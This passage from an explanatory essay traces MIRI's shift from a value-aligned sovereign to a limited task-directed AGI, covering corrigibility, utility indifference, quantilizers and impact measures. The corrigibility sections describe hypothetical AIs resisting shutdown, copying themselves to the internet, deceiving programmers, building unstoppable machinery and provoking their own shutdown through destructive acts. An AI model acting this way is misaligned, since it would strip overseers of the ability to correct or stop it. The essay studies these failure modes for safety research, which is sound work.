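When Christiano asked whether Yudkowsky really thought a pseudo-genie would predict instructions that led to the user's death, Yudkowsky answered "Yes!" Christiano explained the objection elsewhere: the AI might conclude from watching people that they choose whatever maximizes some quantity, get the quantity slightly wrong, and then predict that the user would endorse a fatal plan because it scored highest. Christiano found this unconvincing because any human can see that the prediction is comically bad. But he acknowledged that the question is how far it looks comical only because we are humans predicting other humans. Ryan Carey, another commenter, thought the crater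 argument held for actions that people might ordinarily take. He expected the old problems to return when an AI searches for the *best* action, because it would then consider actions outside that range.

In a reply on December 31, Yudkowsky (2015) mostly accepted the weak claim but not the strong one. He described ten barrels that a human can look into and an AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the human says "red". The tenth contains white balls, the AI predicts "red", and the human is appalled. The error is obvious to the human, but it was a reasonable guess from the AI's evidence. The barrels stand for philosophical questions on which past answers don't determine the next one. Christiano's claim depends on how stupid the mistake looks to us, which an AI may have no way of knowing.

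Small errors could also add up. Imagine an important remark that the human would make in at least 1 of every 100 rounds of instructions. An AI that always predicts the likeliest response will leave the remark out every time. It will be right in up to 99 rounds out of 100, and it will never hear the warning. The AI could instead draw its predictions at random in proportion to their probability. But if it gives the remark an independent 1 percent chance in each round, there is still a

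0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent

chance that the remark never comes up in 100 rounds. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that a good predictor would notice that the remark was overdue. He thought an AI with only a partial understanding of people might not, especially if there was no final round and things just got gradually worse over a million of them.

Yudkowsky's most general complaint was that Christiano had assumed the conclusion. He said that if someone could write down a design that does useful pivotal things and never kills anyone unless it makes a factual error, they would already have a full solution to Friendly AI in principle. Christiano said he was claiming much less. He thought that if researchers had a genie that works safely with a lot of human involvement, they could see how to make one that works with very little.

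Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how to handle the remaining harms, but neither wanted the first powerful AI to settle population ethics, so their dispute leaves much of the first explanation intact. Yudkowsky thought a cautious genie might make a burrito safely even if it couldn't predict what humans would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. Christiano didn't think this made the problem easier. Yudkowsky's argument is probably better if the AI searches hard for extreme plans, because such a search tends to find cases where predictions fail. If the AI stays close to what people ordinarily do, Christiano's crater example is quite reassuring, though it's less clear that such an AI could carry out a pivotal act.

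Yudkowsky thought he and Christiano had different instincts about errors. He compared building a safe superhuman AI to building a space shuttle that one O-ring at the wrong temperature could destroy, and he suspected that Christiano did not share his sense that seemingly minor flaws can be fatal. Christiano agreed that they differed about the chance of disaster but attributed most of their practical disagreements to different approaches to research. According to another comment on Arbital, apparently also by Christiano, researchers can probably turn almost all of these problems into ordinary learning problems. Yudkowsky worried about whether anyone could test this disagreement before the stage at which a mistake would be fatal.

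### Yudkowsky's odds

During the same exchange, Yudkowsky compared the difficulty of the two goals. He gave a probability of more than 50 percent that a sovereign running something like CEV is "a LOT harder to build (and know that you've built)" than an online genie.

He also reserved some probability for the possibility that almost all the difficulty might lie in getting an AI to do anything you specify at all, and in keeping its goals stable as it changes. In that case, going from the genie to the sovereign would add only 1 percent more real difficulty. He didn't say how likely he thought this was. We can't calculate it by subtracting his probability for "a lot" from 100 percent, because the added difficulty could also fall between "a lot" and 1 percent.

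Any explanation of MIRI's change of goal should distinguish between an AI that misunderstands its instructions and one that understands them but doesn't care. Asking an AI for less reduces the risk of misunderstanding. But if nearly all the danger comes from the AI not caring about its instructions, asking for less makes it little safer.

### Decision theory and other leftovers

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, has long objected that the builders of MIRI's sovereign would be putting novel and controversial philosophy into a machine. In the discussion under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, he said he would press this objection a bit less against a task-directed AGI, but that even this AI would have "philosophical dependencies like decision theory". In the Forethought interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*, he discusses whether we have to understand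 how philosophical reasoning works before we can trust AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future.

A decision theory specifies how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and goals. Yudkowsky agreed that intelligence alone would not give an AI the right decision theory, and this was part of his case for keeping humans involved. For example, an AI whose decision theory leads it to give in to blackmail may see no reason to change that.

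A limited task does remove some of these problems. In the puzzle called *Pascal's mugging*, a stranger threatens an AI with some enormous harm unless it hands over what he wants. Suppose the AI thinks there is one chance in a trillion that he can kill a quadrillion people (10¹⁵). If it counts every life equally and simply multiplies, the expected loss is

10⁻¹² × 10¹⁵ = 1,000 lives

and it gives in. An AI whose utility is 1 if a car is pink and 0 if it isn't has much less to lose. The threat can change its expected utility by at most one part in a trillion, however terrible the harm. But the stranger could threaten to wreck the car instead, and an AI that cares only about the car might then give him whatever he asks for. Dai is right that someone still has to decide how the AI should respond, although the operators can decide this for some cases without a complete theory.

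Dai's second objection was that he didn't think there was a suitable task for the operators to choose. If an AI burned all the GPUs, he argued, people would start making new ones the next day and the race would resume. To prevent this, the AI might have to keep watching for years and judge which new projects were dangerous. That is a much bigger job than destroying chips once, and it would bring back much of the judgment that the builders had hoped to leave out.

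### How much this explains

One attraction of the second goal is that it requires less philosophy, and Rob Bensinger confirmed that MIRI saw it this way. After a conversation with Yudkowsky, he wrote that a pivotal act is a far more "philosophically shallow" topic than CEV. Focusing on CEV had tempted people into moral philosophy. The task of making two identical strawberries sounded almost comically unphilosophical, but it still involved what MIRI regarded as the key obstacles.

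This reason can explain a change of goal only if it was new or had become much stronger. Human values did not become more complicated between 2004 and 2015, but Yudkowsky may have changed his mind about how much work a limited design would save. In 2012, he said in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that people building an oracle that makes plans would have to solve the same sorts of problems as people building a Friendly AI, and that he would want the same kind of team for both. By the end of 2015, he thought a sovereign was probably a lot harder than a genie. The following March, Yudkowsky (2016) wrote in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* that MIRI and related organizations had recently become more interested in sponsoring technical work on these subproblems. The timing fits, but the 2012 remark was about the kinds of problems a team would face, and it is compatible with one project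 being much harder than the other.

In 2018, however, Yudkowsky told Sam Harris that the strawberry order already involves 90 percent of the work of alignment, if not 99 percent. On the lower figure, everything else adds about 11 percent (10/90) to the work of the limited task. On the higher figure, it adds about 1 percent (1/99), a possibility he had given only some weight in 2015. These figures are rough, and the last few percent of the work could still carry a large share of the risk, particularly if nobody can test it beforehand. But they make it hard to believe that MIRI gave up on a sovereign mainly because human values were too much to specify.

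Bensinger also wrote that MIRI changed its goal because AI was advancing too quickly for anyone to work out the details of CEV in time, and because the methods that were succeeding produced systems much harder to understand and aim than Yudkowsky had expected in 2001. Nate Soares skimmed this account and said it didn't quite match his own recollections, so it is not an official history. Dai, who disagrees with MIRI about a great deal, likewise thinks new evidence about the technical difficulty of alignment was the main reason it gave up its earlier plan. Having less of human value to specify helps explain why MIRI chose a bounded task as an easier alternative to a sovereign, but not why it began looking for an easier alternative.

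## Second explanation: a limited system may be easier to correct and contain

In a 2017 talk at Google, Nate Soares returned to Mickey Mouse's broomstick, which floods the workshop because its score depends only on the cauldron being full. MIRI's transcript, *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, explains that a broom already 99.9 percent sure of success keeps pouring in case the cauldron has a leak or "full" means slightly above the brim.

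Soares thought Mickey had made two mistakes. First, the score he gave the broom left out most of what he cared about. His own score would have included −10 for a flooded workshop, −1,000,000 if someone died, +0.2 if the whole thing was funny, and much more. Second, he told the broom to maximize its expected score. Fixing the first mistake only partly makes up for the second. If Mickey adds a penalty for flooding, the broom will avoid floods, but it will keep looking for other ways to improve on 99.9 percent, and some of those may cause harm he forgot to penalize.

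An AI with a properly limited goal could still contain a subprocess that pursues its own goal without limit. Soares's example was a subprocess that tries to optimize the system's use of memory. If the builders don't know that it is doing this without limit, the AI's limited overall goal may not protect them.

So the second explanation depends on the claim that engineers can make a limited system correctable and keep it contained, and that this is easier than getting a sovereign right the first time. It can't depend on the idea that small tasks require only small efforts.

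### What a task makes possible

Arbital lists three advantages of a task-directed AGI besides having a goal that is simpler to describe. The AGI can ask its operators questions during the job, its builders can limit its power, and its task can be finished.

Asking questions helps most while humans still understand something better than the AI does. Christiano pointed out that people supply only the goals in the usual picture of AI control, whereas here they would also supply an ability, mainly the ability to predict other people. A strictly superhuman AI would not need that help. Yudkowsky agreed, at least for early genies.

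A task-directed AGI's power can be limited because it needs only enough to do its task, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Arbital adds that someone must first solve the safety problems involved. A commenter under *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* doubted that intelligence comes in modest amounts at all. The commenter's analogy was a calculator, which can be perfect if its builder understands arithmetic and will be hopeless otherwise, so it is hard to imagine a "minimal" arithmetician. If there is a similarly simple recipe for intelligence, an AI might have the highest level of intelligence from the start. This is speculative, and builders could still restrict the AI's hardware or the subjects it thinks about, but they may not be able to choose any level of capability they like.

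The third advantage exists only if the AI stops preferring outcomes in which it has done more work, which the broom never did.

The broom also shows why Yudkowsky wanted researchers to list a sovereign's problems before they turned to tasks. A sovereign might get human values wrong, damage its own goal while rewriting its code, resist being switched off, or seize whatever resources it could use. The broom has much less to get wrong about human values, and its builders could perhaps stop it from rewriting itself. But the last two problems remain, because the broom still scores higher if nobody switches it off, and higher again if it controls more water.

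Keeping the power to turn the AI off is also a bigger problem with a task-directed AGI than under CEV. Under CEV, the programmers would eventually give up that power, but the operators of a task-directed AGI need to keep it throughout, because they intend to give the AI further orders and may discover mistakes at any point.

### The shutdown button

When the workshop floods, Mickey tries to stop the broom and fails. Soares thought this failure was realistic, because an AI that is good at prediction can work out that it will score lower if someone switches it off. It may then find ways to prevent that, such as copying itself to the internet or tricking the programmers into thinking it is safer than it is.

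Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at any hint of betrayal. This would be only a slight extra difficulty for a sufficiently intelligent AI, which could try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent, so that it would gain nothing by interfering.

He later worked on the idea with three MIRI researchers, including Yudkowsky. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced their work that October as a new problem area in Friendly AI research, and they presented it at a workshop the following January. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) expected a corrigible AI not only to let people switch it off, but also to avoid manipulating or deceiving its programmers, to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and to make any new system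 it builds corrigible too. They considered corrigibility important enough that failing to achieve it would justify abandoning a project.

Soares and colleagues rejected two easy solutions. One was to penalize deception, which would give the AI a reason to look for ways of misleading people that don't fit the programmers' definition of deception. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They thought nobody should build a machine that searches for such loopholes, even if the search fails.

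The other approach is to make the AI uncertain about its goal, so that it will listen to people. But the programmers may give it the wrong rule for resolving that uncertainty. Suppose they tell it to maximize everyone's internal satisfaction, expecting to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The AI will try to learn whether opiates or stimulants make people feel better, but it will still resist attempts to turn it off and stop it from drugging them.

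To study the problem precisely, they used a model with three steps. The AI takes an action a₁. The programmers then press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the AI makes an observation o that includes which of these they did. Finally the AI takes a second action a₂. There are two utility functions to combine. Uₙ is the programmers' first attempt at describing what they want during normal operation, which may contain errors, and Uₛ rewards shutting down safely. The combined function U should meet five conditions:

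1. The AI shuts down if the programmers press the button.
2. It has no reason to stop them from pressing it.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or get someone else to.
4. It builds new agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues Uₙ.

The obvious method is to use Uₙ if nobody presses the button and Uₛ if somebody does. Suppose the AI expects 10 units of utility from finishing its work and 1 from shutting down. It would give up almost 9 units to stop the programmers from pressing the button. If shutting down were worth more than working, it would have an incentive to get the button pressed, and it might deliberately do something harmful to make the programmers press it.

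Utility indifference removes the difference between the two cases by adding a correction f:

U(a₁, o, a₂) = Uₙ(a₁, o, a₂) if the programmers leave the button alone

U(a₁, o, a₂) = Uₛ(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if they press it

where

f(a₁) = E[Uₙ | not pressed; a₁] − E[Uₛ | pressed; a₁]

and E stands for the value the AI expects, given its first action and what happens to the button. In the example, f = 10 − 1 = 9, so shutting down is now worth 1 + 9 = 10, the same as carrying on. Because f depends only on the first action, it doesn't affect what the AI does after someone presses the button, and the AI shuts down as it should. Nor will it accept any cost, however small, just to make the button more or less likely to go down.

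But the formula fails the fourth condition completely. Imagine that the AI is about to write software for heavy machinery on a construction site. It can make the machines obey shutdown commands, or it can save a little time by leaving that out. Here are some invented numbers:

| | Machines obey | Machines don't obey |
|---|---|---|
| Expected Uₙ if nobody presses the button | 10 | 10.01 |
| Expected Uₛ if somebody does | 1 | −1,000,000 |
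| Correction f | 9 | 1,000,010.01 |
| Expected U in either case | 10 | 10.01 |

The AI chooses the machines that nobody can stop, because the correction makes up for however badly Uₛ rates the result. The formula makes the AI act as if nobody will ever press the button. Soares said in 2017 that such a system would not tamper with the button, but would approve an update that deleted every reference to it as dead code.

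The formula also breaks the third condition, though less obviously. Suppose the AI will get 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays up only if the coin lands heads, so the expected value of Uₙ given that nobody presses it is 10. The correction makes the case where the button is pressed worth 10 as well, so the AI builds the arm. This is harmless with a coin, but an AI that can't reach its own button might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever an outcome scores poorly under Uₙ, so that the programmers will press the button.

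Soares and colleagues thought that better reasoning about hypothetical situations might fix the coin problem. The machinery problem looked harder, because the method is designed to compensate the AI for shutdown. Armstrong's own version avoids the machinery problem, but gives the AI a reason to act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

"Corrigibility" also assumed that somebody could write down Uₛ, the utility function for shutting down, which is difficult. Whoever writes it must decide what shutting down requires. If the signal comes while an AI is halfway through putting up a building, stopping the machines at once might endanger people nearby, but dismantling everything it has started could mean leaving part of itself running for days.

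The button was only a toy model, and they didn't expect anyone to install one like it. Their results rule out one natural way of writing obedience into a utility function, but they don't prove that a correctable AI is impossible. The group suggested that a solution might need to drop utility maximization. The results also count against the idea that a limited task makes an AI correctable, because the mathematics still applies when Uₙ is as modest as filling a cauldron.

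### Corrigibility in 2026

The five conditions have stayed in use longer than the formula. In a workshop paper that January, Nayebi (2026) restated them as the definition of corrigibility. Nayebi also described corrigibility as a more "universally neutral" safety target than a specification of all of human value, since the AI only has to let people correct, modify or shut it down. So part of corrigibility's appeal is the one described in the first explanation, that it leaves less philosophy to work out. It would leave the least if people could add corrigibility to an AI whatever its other goals were, but the 2015 results give some reason to doubt that they can. By 2022, Yudkowsky had become very pessimistic about it.

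Christiano's argument is about a different kind of corrigibility, which an AI would learn from people along with their other preferences. The failure of a formula for combining two fixed utility functions is weak evidence against this kind. It depends more on whether the AI will let people fix its early mistakes.

Evidence that a trained model overstepped its assignment would bear only indirectly on the 2015 argument, which concerns an agent that maximizes expected utility and protects itself because shutdown would lower its score. A trained model might overstep because it misunderstood its permissions, or because its training rewarded finished jobs however it finished them. To connect such a case to the argument, researchers would need to find out whether the model oversteps more often when doing so prevents people from stopping it.

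### Choosing from the top one percent

Mild optimization already exists in video games, where designers limit how far ahead a computer opponent can search so that people enjoy playing against it. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, mention this as a way to handle the goal of challenging the player but not too much, which is hard to write down. They wanted a method that would still work if the AI were far more capable than its designers.

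Bostrom had suggested telling the AI to accept any plan that is good enough, but a plan that floods the workshop can also pass that test.

Jessica Taylor's alternative was the *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. It starts from a base distribution γ, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take each. The AI ranks these actions by expected utility, discards all but the top fraction q, and picks one of the rest at random, still weighted by γ. If γ describes human actions and q = 0.01, the AI acts as a person would in their best 1% of cases.

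The attraction is a limit on how much harm this can cause. When the AI discards everything outside the top fraction, the probabilities of the remaining actions grow to fill the gap, but none can become more than 1/q times as likely as before. So for any cost c that is never negative,

expected c for the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected c under γ

Suppose a human doing the job has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance for a quantilizer with q = 0.01 is then at most

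100 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/10,000

With q = 0.1 the limit falls to 1 in 100,000, but the AI will usually choose a less effective plan. The builders don't have to list the possible catastrophes, because the limit holds for every kind of harm, including kinds they never thought of. Taylor also showed that quantilizing gets the most utility of any strategy with this sort of guarantee.

An AI that looks for a good-enough plan might decide to build a maximizer to do the work. A quantilizer may even avoid this problem. Humans would rarely build a maximizer, so that plan has a low probability under γ and the quantilizer is unlikely to choose it.

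For a pivotal act, however, the bound may be worthless. Suppose only one in a billion of the plans a human might try would work, and that all of those rank at the top. To be sure of choosing one, the AI needs q to be about one in a billion. The limit on the chance of catastrophe then becomes

1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000

which is no limit at all, because a probability can't exceed 1. According to Taylor and colleagues, the main problem with quantilizers is finding a base distribution that is safe to sample from and whose top 1 percent will probably get the job done. This seems achievable for tasks that people can nearly do themselves. Nobody can copy a strawberry cell by cell, and the tasks that could end the acute risk period may be just as far beyond us.

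MIRI also acknowledged that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. For example, suppose a disaster requires three odd choices in a row, and a human has a 1 percent chance of making each. The human will cause the disaster about once in a million attempts. But if the odd choice scores highest each time, it makes up the whole top 1 percent, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will make all three with certainty.

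It is also unclear how to produce a quantilizer with current methods. One of the people behind a proposal for risk-averse AIs, asked about the idea by a reader of Forethought's newsletter, called it "cool" but said that how to train one was an open problem. The risk-averse AIs in that proposal would get less utility from each additional gain. If utility is the square root of resources, for instance, a certain payment of 100 is worth 10, while a 5 percent chance of seizing 10,000 is worth 0.05 × 100 = 5. The AI prefers the payment, whereas an AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would gamble. This could make a large, risky grab for power less attractive. It would not have helped Mickey, because his broom already got no utility from a second cauldron of water and was only trying to make sure the first was full.

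### A house that nobody may enter

The simplest way to get low impact is to charge the AI for changing things. Taylor and colleagues describe a proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein. The AI predicts a few key features of the world, V, first on the assumption that it follows its plan π and then on the assumption that it follows a "null" plan, such as doing nothing, written ∅. The bigger the difference between the two forecasts, the bigger the penalty. One way to write this is

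score(π) = E[U | π] − λ × D(V given π, V given ∅)

where D is the distance between the forecasts and λ sets how heavily the distance counts. One measure of D, the *earth mover's distance*, treats each forecast as a pile of earth and asks how much earth someone would have to move, and how far, to turn one pile into the other.

Suppose the operator orders a house. Living there may affect the operator's career and the local economy for years, and all of that counts as impact. Say the house is worth 10 units of utility, building it has an impact of 3, living in it adds another 4, and the penalty weight λ is 1. The AI scores 10 − 7 = 3 if it builds the house and hands over the keys, but 10 − 3 = 7 if it builds the house and keeps the operator out. Raising λ doesn't help, because the locked house always scores higher than the open one, and once λ is above about 3.3, the AI scores best by building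 nothing.

The penalty applies to a task's intended effects as well as its side effects. This is a problem for a cancer cure, because the cured patients go on to live for decades, and a bigger one for a pivotal act, because its purpose is to change the world's future. A very capable AI might also go to great lengths to reduce its impact. In his exchange with Christiano on Arbital, Yudkowsky warned that a naive version of the penalty could lead an AI to rearrange the whole universe to minimize "impact".

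Taylor and colleagues suggested penalizing only the effects that don't follow from achieving the goal. The operator could then live in the house without adding to the penalty. But this distinction doesn't quite match what people want. If the house collapses because of a bad design, that follows from building it, even though nobody wants it. The operator expects to spend money on materials, but that spending doesn't follow from the finished house. The AI would therefore still need to ask about some effects, and it would still be difficult to decide which ones are worth a person's attention.

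### Why MIRI took up these problems

Impact measures, mild optimization and a broader version of corrigibility make up three of the eight topics in the 2016 agenda:

| Topic | What researchers were trying to build |
|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | An AI that notices when its training examples don't settle a case, and asks |
| Robust human imitation | An AI that can do difficult work the way a human would |
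| Informed oversight | An AI that helps a human judge its work accurately |
| Generalizable environmental goals | An AI that delivers a real sandwich, even if it could fool the camera with a picture of one |
| Conservative concepts | An AI that makes an ordinary screwdriver when asked for one, and not a minuscule object that technically qualifies |
| Impact measures | An AI that achieves its goal with few side effects |
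| Mild optimization | An AI that stops when it has done the job well enough |
| Averting instrumental incentives | An AI with no built-in reason to deceive its operators or compete for resources |

MIRI's *New paper* (2016) explains that the first three methods would make AI safer by giving it less autonomy, while the other five are for situations in which humans can't supervise it. The methods can also back each other up. If a cooking robot has a nearly empty fridge and considers cooking the cat, a robot that identifies ambiguity will ask whether cats are food, and a robot with a conservative concept of food will assume they aren't. MIRI hoped that a system with several of these features would deserve much more confidence than a system with one. It also wanted a hedge in case some of the problems turned out to be unsolvable.

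This is good evidence that engineering was part of MIRI's case for the second goal. Taylor and colleagues concluded that a conservative, low-impact, mildly optimizing superintelligence would be much easier to use safely than one that tries to literally maximize something. The first kind of system is close to a task-directed AGI. They also chose topics that seemed tractable in the machine learning of the time. Soares made the connection more directly in his 2017 talk, saying that reducing accident risk requires starting with goals of limited scope, before anyone tries to "solve" all of morality.

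But the agenda does not fit the second goal perfectly. Taylor and colleagues wanted methods that would keep working as AI became more capable, and such methods would also be useful for developing a sovereign. They considered a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depended on the AI not knowing some fact it could discover. The behaviorist genie depends on this kind of ignorance about human minds.

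Much of this interest also came before the change of goal. Armstrong was writing about indifference in 2010, when CEV was still the plan. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the agenda MIRI drafted in 2014, already had a section on designing agents that tolerate errors, next to one on specifying values. A team building a sovereign also needs to correct it during development, so this research doesn't by itself show which AI the researchers expected to build.

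MIRI had not solved these problems either when it told its donors about the two-step plan in September 2016. Its best-known work on corrigibility had shown how a promising formula fails. It had no satisfactory impact measure, and no quantilizer that was both safe and strong enough for a pivotal act. Soares admitted in 2017 that even with an arbitrarily large computer, he could not make a smarter-than-human AI put a strawberry on a plate without risking a catastrophe, or make one pursue a simple open-ended goal such as filling the universe with diamond. So MIRI can't have switched to a limited AI because it had learned how to build one safely. At most, it had come to believe that researchers could start on the problems of limited AI with the tools they had.

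MIRI's own explanation for the new agenda had more to do with timing. It intended the work to help most if advanced AI arrived relatively soon and developed fairly directly from the machine learning of the time. The older agenda relied on fewer assumptions about when AI would arrive and what it would look like. MIRI now renamed it from "Aligning superintelligence with human interests" to "Agent foundations for aligning machine intelligence with human interests". Taylor introduced the new research in a talk that year, which MIRI published as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. She said it was plausible that future AGI would have a lot in common with the machine learning systems of the day. If she was right, researchers might not have time to finish a general theory of reliable reasoning before someone built an AGI without it.

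## Third explanation: less time and more rivals

Two people close to MIRI have described the change of goal in some detail, and both attribute it mainly to a shortage of time. One of them, Eli Tyre, recalled that the switch happened "around 2016". He divides MIRI's history into four phases, each starting when MIRI learned something that ruined the previous plan.

| Years | What MIRI believed | The plan |
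|---|---|---|
| About 2000 to 2004 | A much smarter mind will work out what is good and do it | Build a self-improving AI as quickly as possible |
| About 2004 to 2016 | Most such AIs would destroy everything of value unless someone built good values in | Work out the mathematics of thought and of stable self-improvement, then build an AI that implements CEV and let it take charge of the world |
| About 2016 to 2021 | Deep learning can produce AGI by fairly brute-force methods, so AGI will arrive sooner than expected | Learn enough about alignment to build a minimal AGI, restrict it heavily and use it for a pivotal act |
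| From about 2021 | Nobody can finish even that much alignment work in time | Persuade governments to ban large training runs |

Deep learning trains large neural networks by making many small adjustments to the numbers inside them. According to Tyre, MIRI had expected AGI to require deep insight into how thinking works. Researchers with that insight would probably also have understood much of what they needed to align the AGI. But if this kind of brute force is enough, someone can build an AGI without understanding how it thinks.

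The other is Rob Bensinger, who wrote his account after a brief conversation with Yudkowsky. He also gives a shortage of time as a reason, along with the difficulty of understanding and aiming the AIs that the winning methods produced.

Jessica Taylor has said that deep learning disappointed the hope that programmers would write AI algorithms they understood, and so could explain why the AI does what it does. Her example of such an algorithm is minimax, a method for playing board games that assumes the opponent will always make the best reply. Programmers who let training find the algorithm may get a system that works but that they can't explain. Soares confirmed to Taylor that he had supported MIRI's older research agenda for similar reasons.

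On Bensinger's account, deep learning brought the deadline closer and made the work take longer. Only the closer deadline is strategic pressure, because if deep learning had been just as hard to understand but had advanced slowly, MIRI might still have had decades to study it.

Bensinger told readers to treat his history cautiously. Soares said that his own recollections didn't quite match it and that he would have divided the history up differently, "but maybe it's better than nothing". His doubts matter because he had been setting MIRI's strategy for much of the period, though he didn't say which parts he thought were wrong. Tyre offered his four phases only as his understanding. Both accounts need checking against what MIRI wrote at the time.

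### What changed in MIRI's estimates

In April 2017, MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* announced that its senior staff now thought AGI was more likely to arrive early than they had previously believed. One reason was AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which within months had gone from being unable to beat even the weakest professionals in standard play to dominating the best. Although MIRI did not regard AlphaGo as a great conceptual advance, its staff were surprised by how few obstacles DeepMind had met in scaling up existing techniques, and they lowered their estimate of how many breakthroughs AI would need to rival humans at other tasks.

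They also pointed to growing interest and funding, which would probably attract more talented people, and to clearer signs that AGI-related research groups could make money. DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI lab were all openly aiming for AGI.

On average, MIRI's research staff gave a "moderately higher" probability to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. They did not agree on a timeline, and their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not exist by 2035. Tyre's summary, in which MIRI discovers that there isn't time, suggests a much larger change.

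That October, Yudkowsky (2017) explained in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* what he had learned from AlphaGo. He thought that when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, people had mostly learned that a computer can play chess without techniques that generalize. But AlphaGo looked to him like fairly general techniques applied to Go. He also concluded that the human brain's general learning ability was less impressive, and easier to match with a lot of computing power, than he had believed.

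Yudkowsky thought nobody could know whether AGI was ten years away. He cited people who had misjudged their own work, though they should have been in the best position to know. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one.

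The title refers to experiments in which smoke entered a room while students filled out a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10 percent of the time. A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave. Yudkowsky expected every sign of approaching AGI to remain open to dispute, as the smoke was. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted his conclusion that people must either act without knowing how many breakthroughs remain, or wait until it is too late to help much.

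A commenter under the essay compared this to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected number of remaining rolls is always 20, even just before the 1 appears. It is rational for the player to keep expecting 20 more rolls, because the earlier rolls give no warning that the 1 is about to appear.

In these 2017 statements, MIRI said that its estimates had moved toward earlier AGI, partly because of AlphaGo, but it did not connect the new estimates to giving up a sovereign. It concluded instead that its relationships with the leading AI groups mattered more and that it should concentrate more on AGI that resembled existing machine learning. It said it had already been moving in both directions for other reasons. Task-directed AGI appeared only in a list of topics MIRI planned to write about. That December, MIRI referred its donors to the update and to Yudkowsky's essay to explain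 why it wanted to explore new research directions and hire engineers.

The evidence for "more rivals" is also mixed. By 2017, several well-funded groups wanted to build AGI. But MIRI reasoned that if AGI came soon, fewer important new groups would have time to enter the field, and the existing ones would have more influence. In December, MIRI thought the developer could be anything from a small Silicon Valley startup to a large multinational collaboration.

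### Why a deadline favors the smaller project

Even a modest change in timelines can make a big difference to which plan looks best. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous AGI has a 1 in 20 chance of arriving in any given year, as in the commenter's game. Aligning a limited AGI takes 10 years of work, and aligning a sovereign takes 30. The chances of finishing in time are

limited AGI: 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60 percent

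sovereign: 0.95³⁰ ≈ 21 percent

If the yearly chance rises to 1 in 10, these become

limited AGI: 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 35 percent

sovereign: 0.90³⁰ ≈ 4 percent

Both projects are now less likely to finish in time, but the limited AGI was about three times as likely as the sovereign to do so and is now about eight times as likely. The argument works for anyone who thinks AGI could arrive before the longer project is done, even if they don't know when it will arrive.

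The argument depends heavily on the 20-year difference between the projects. Suppose the limited AGI involves 90 or 99 percent of the work needed for a sovereign, as Yudkowsky's remark about the strawberries implies, and that years of research are proportional to work. If the limited AGI takes 10 years, a sovereign takes about 11.1 or 10.1 years. If the deadline has a 1 in 20 chance of arriving each year, the sovereign has a 57 or 60 percent chance of being ready in time, almost the same as the limited AGI's. A deadline would then be a poor reason to prefer one to the other.

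Strategic pressure can explain the choice only if a sovereign takes much longer to build than a task-directed AGI, or if the last few percent of the work can't be hurried because nobody can test a sovereign safely. Judging by his odds on sovereigns and genies, Yudkowsky seems to have believed something like this in 2015.

MIRI's record suggests that even the shorter project was going slowly. Each year Soares predicted how much progress its public research would make, on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). Most of the 2016 agenda, including its work on impact measures and mild optimization, fell under "error tolerance" and "value specification". According to MIRI, he had predicted a 3 for each in 2016, but error tolerance got a 1 and value specification got a 2. For 2017 he predicted a 1 for both. So MIRI was expecting AGI earlier just as progress on the problems of a limited AGI was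 falling behind his forecasts. These scores cover only published results, though, and MIRI was about to keep more of its work private to avoid helping others build AGI faster.

### What a large lead makes possible

An AGI will be slower and less efficient if it has to ask permission, think about only a few permitted subjects and stop when it has done well enough. If rivals have AIs of similar ability, it will probably lose to them.

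This was one of the main disagreements between MIRI and Paul Christiano. Taylor called an AI *competitive* if it is nearly as efficient as any other AI people could build, whether aligned or not. Christiano wanted aligned AI to be competitive. Since safety researchers are a small minority in the field, he thought they should look for ways to align whatever technology worked best, including deep learning, without making it much less capable.

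MIRI did not think its limited AGI had to be competitive. In the discussion under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Taylor recalled that people at MIRI expected a much bigger *capability overhang*, meaning unused potential that the first AGI could suddenly draw on. For example, the world might already have enough computers to run a superintelligence and lack only the right program. The project that found the program would be far enough ahead to use an AGI "WAY less efficient" than the best it could have built.

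Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an unrestricted AGI could do research 1,000 times as fast as anything its rivals have, and that safety restrictions cut its speed to 1 percent of that. The restricted AGI would still be 10 times as fast as its rivals. If the unrestricted AGI were only 5 times as fast, the same restrictions would leave it one-twentieth as fast as its rivals.

So fast local takeoff supports the second goal in two ways. It is a reason to worry about whoever comes first, and it gives the leading project a large enough advantage that it can give up some of it for safety. Someone who expects progress to be gradual and widely shared, as Robin Hanson did, has little reason to think that a deliberately weakened AGI could decide the outcome.

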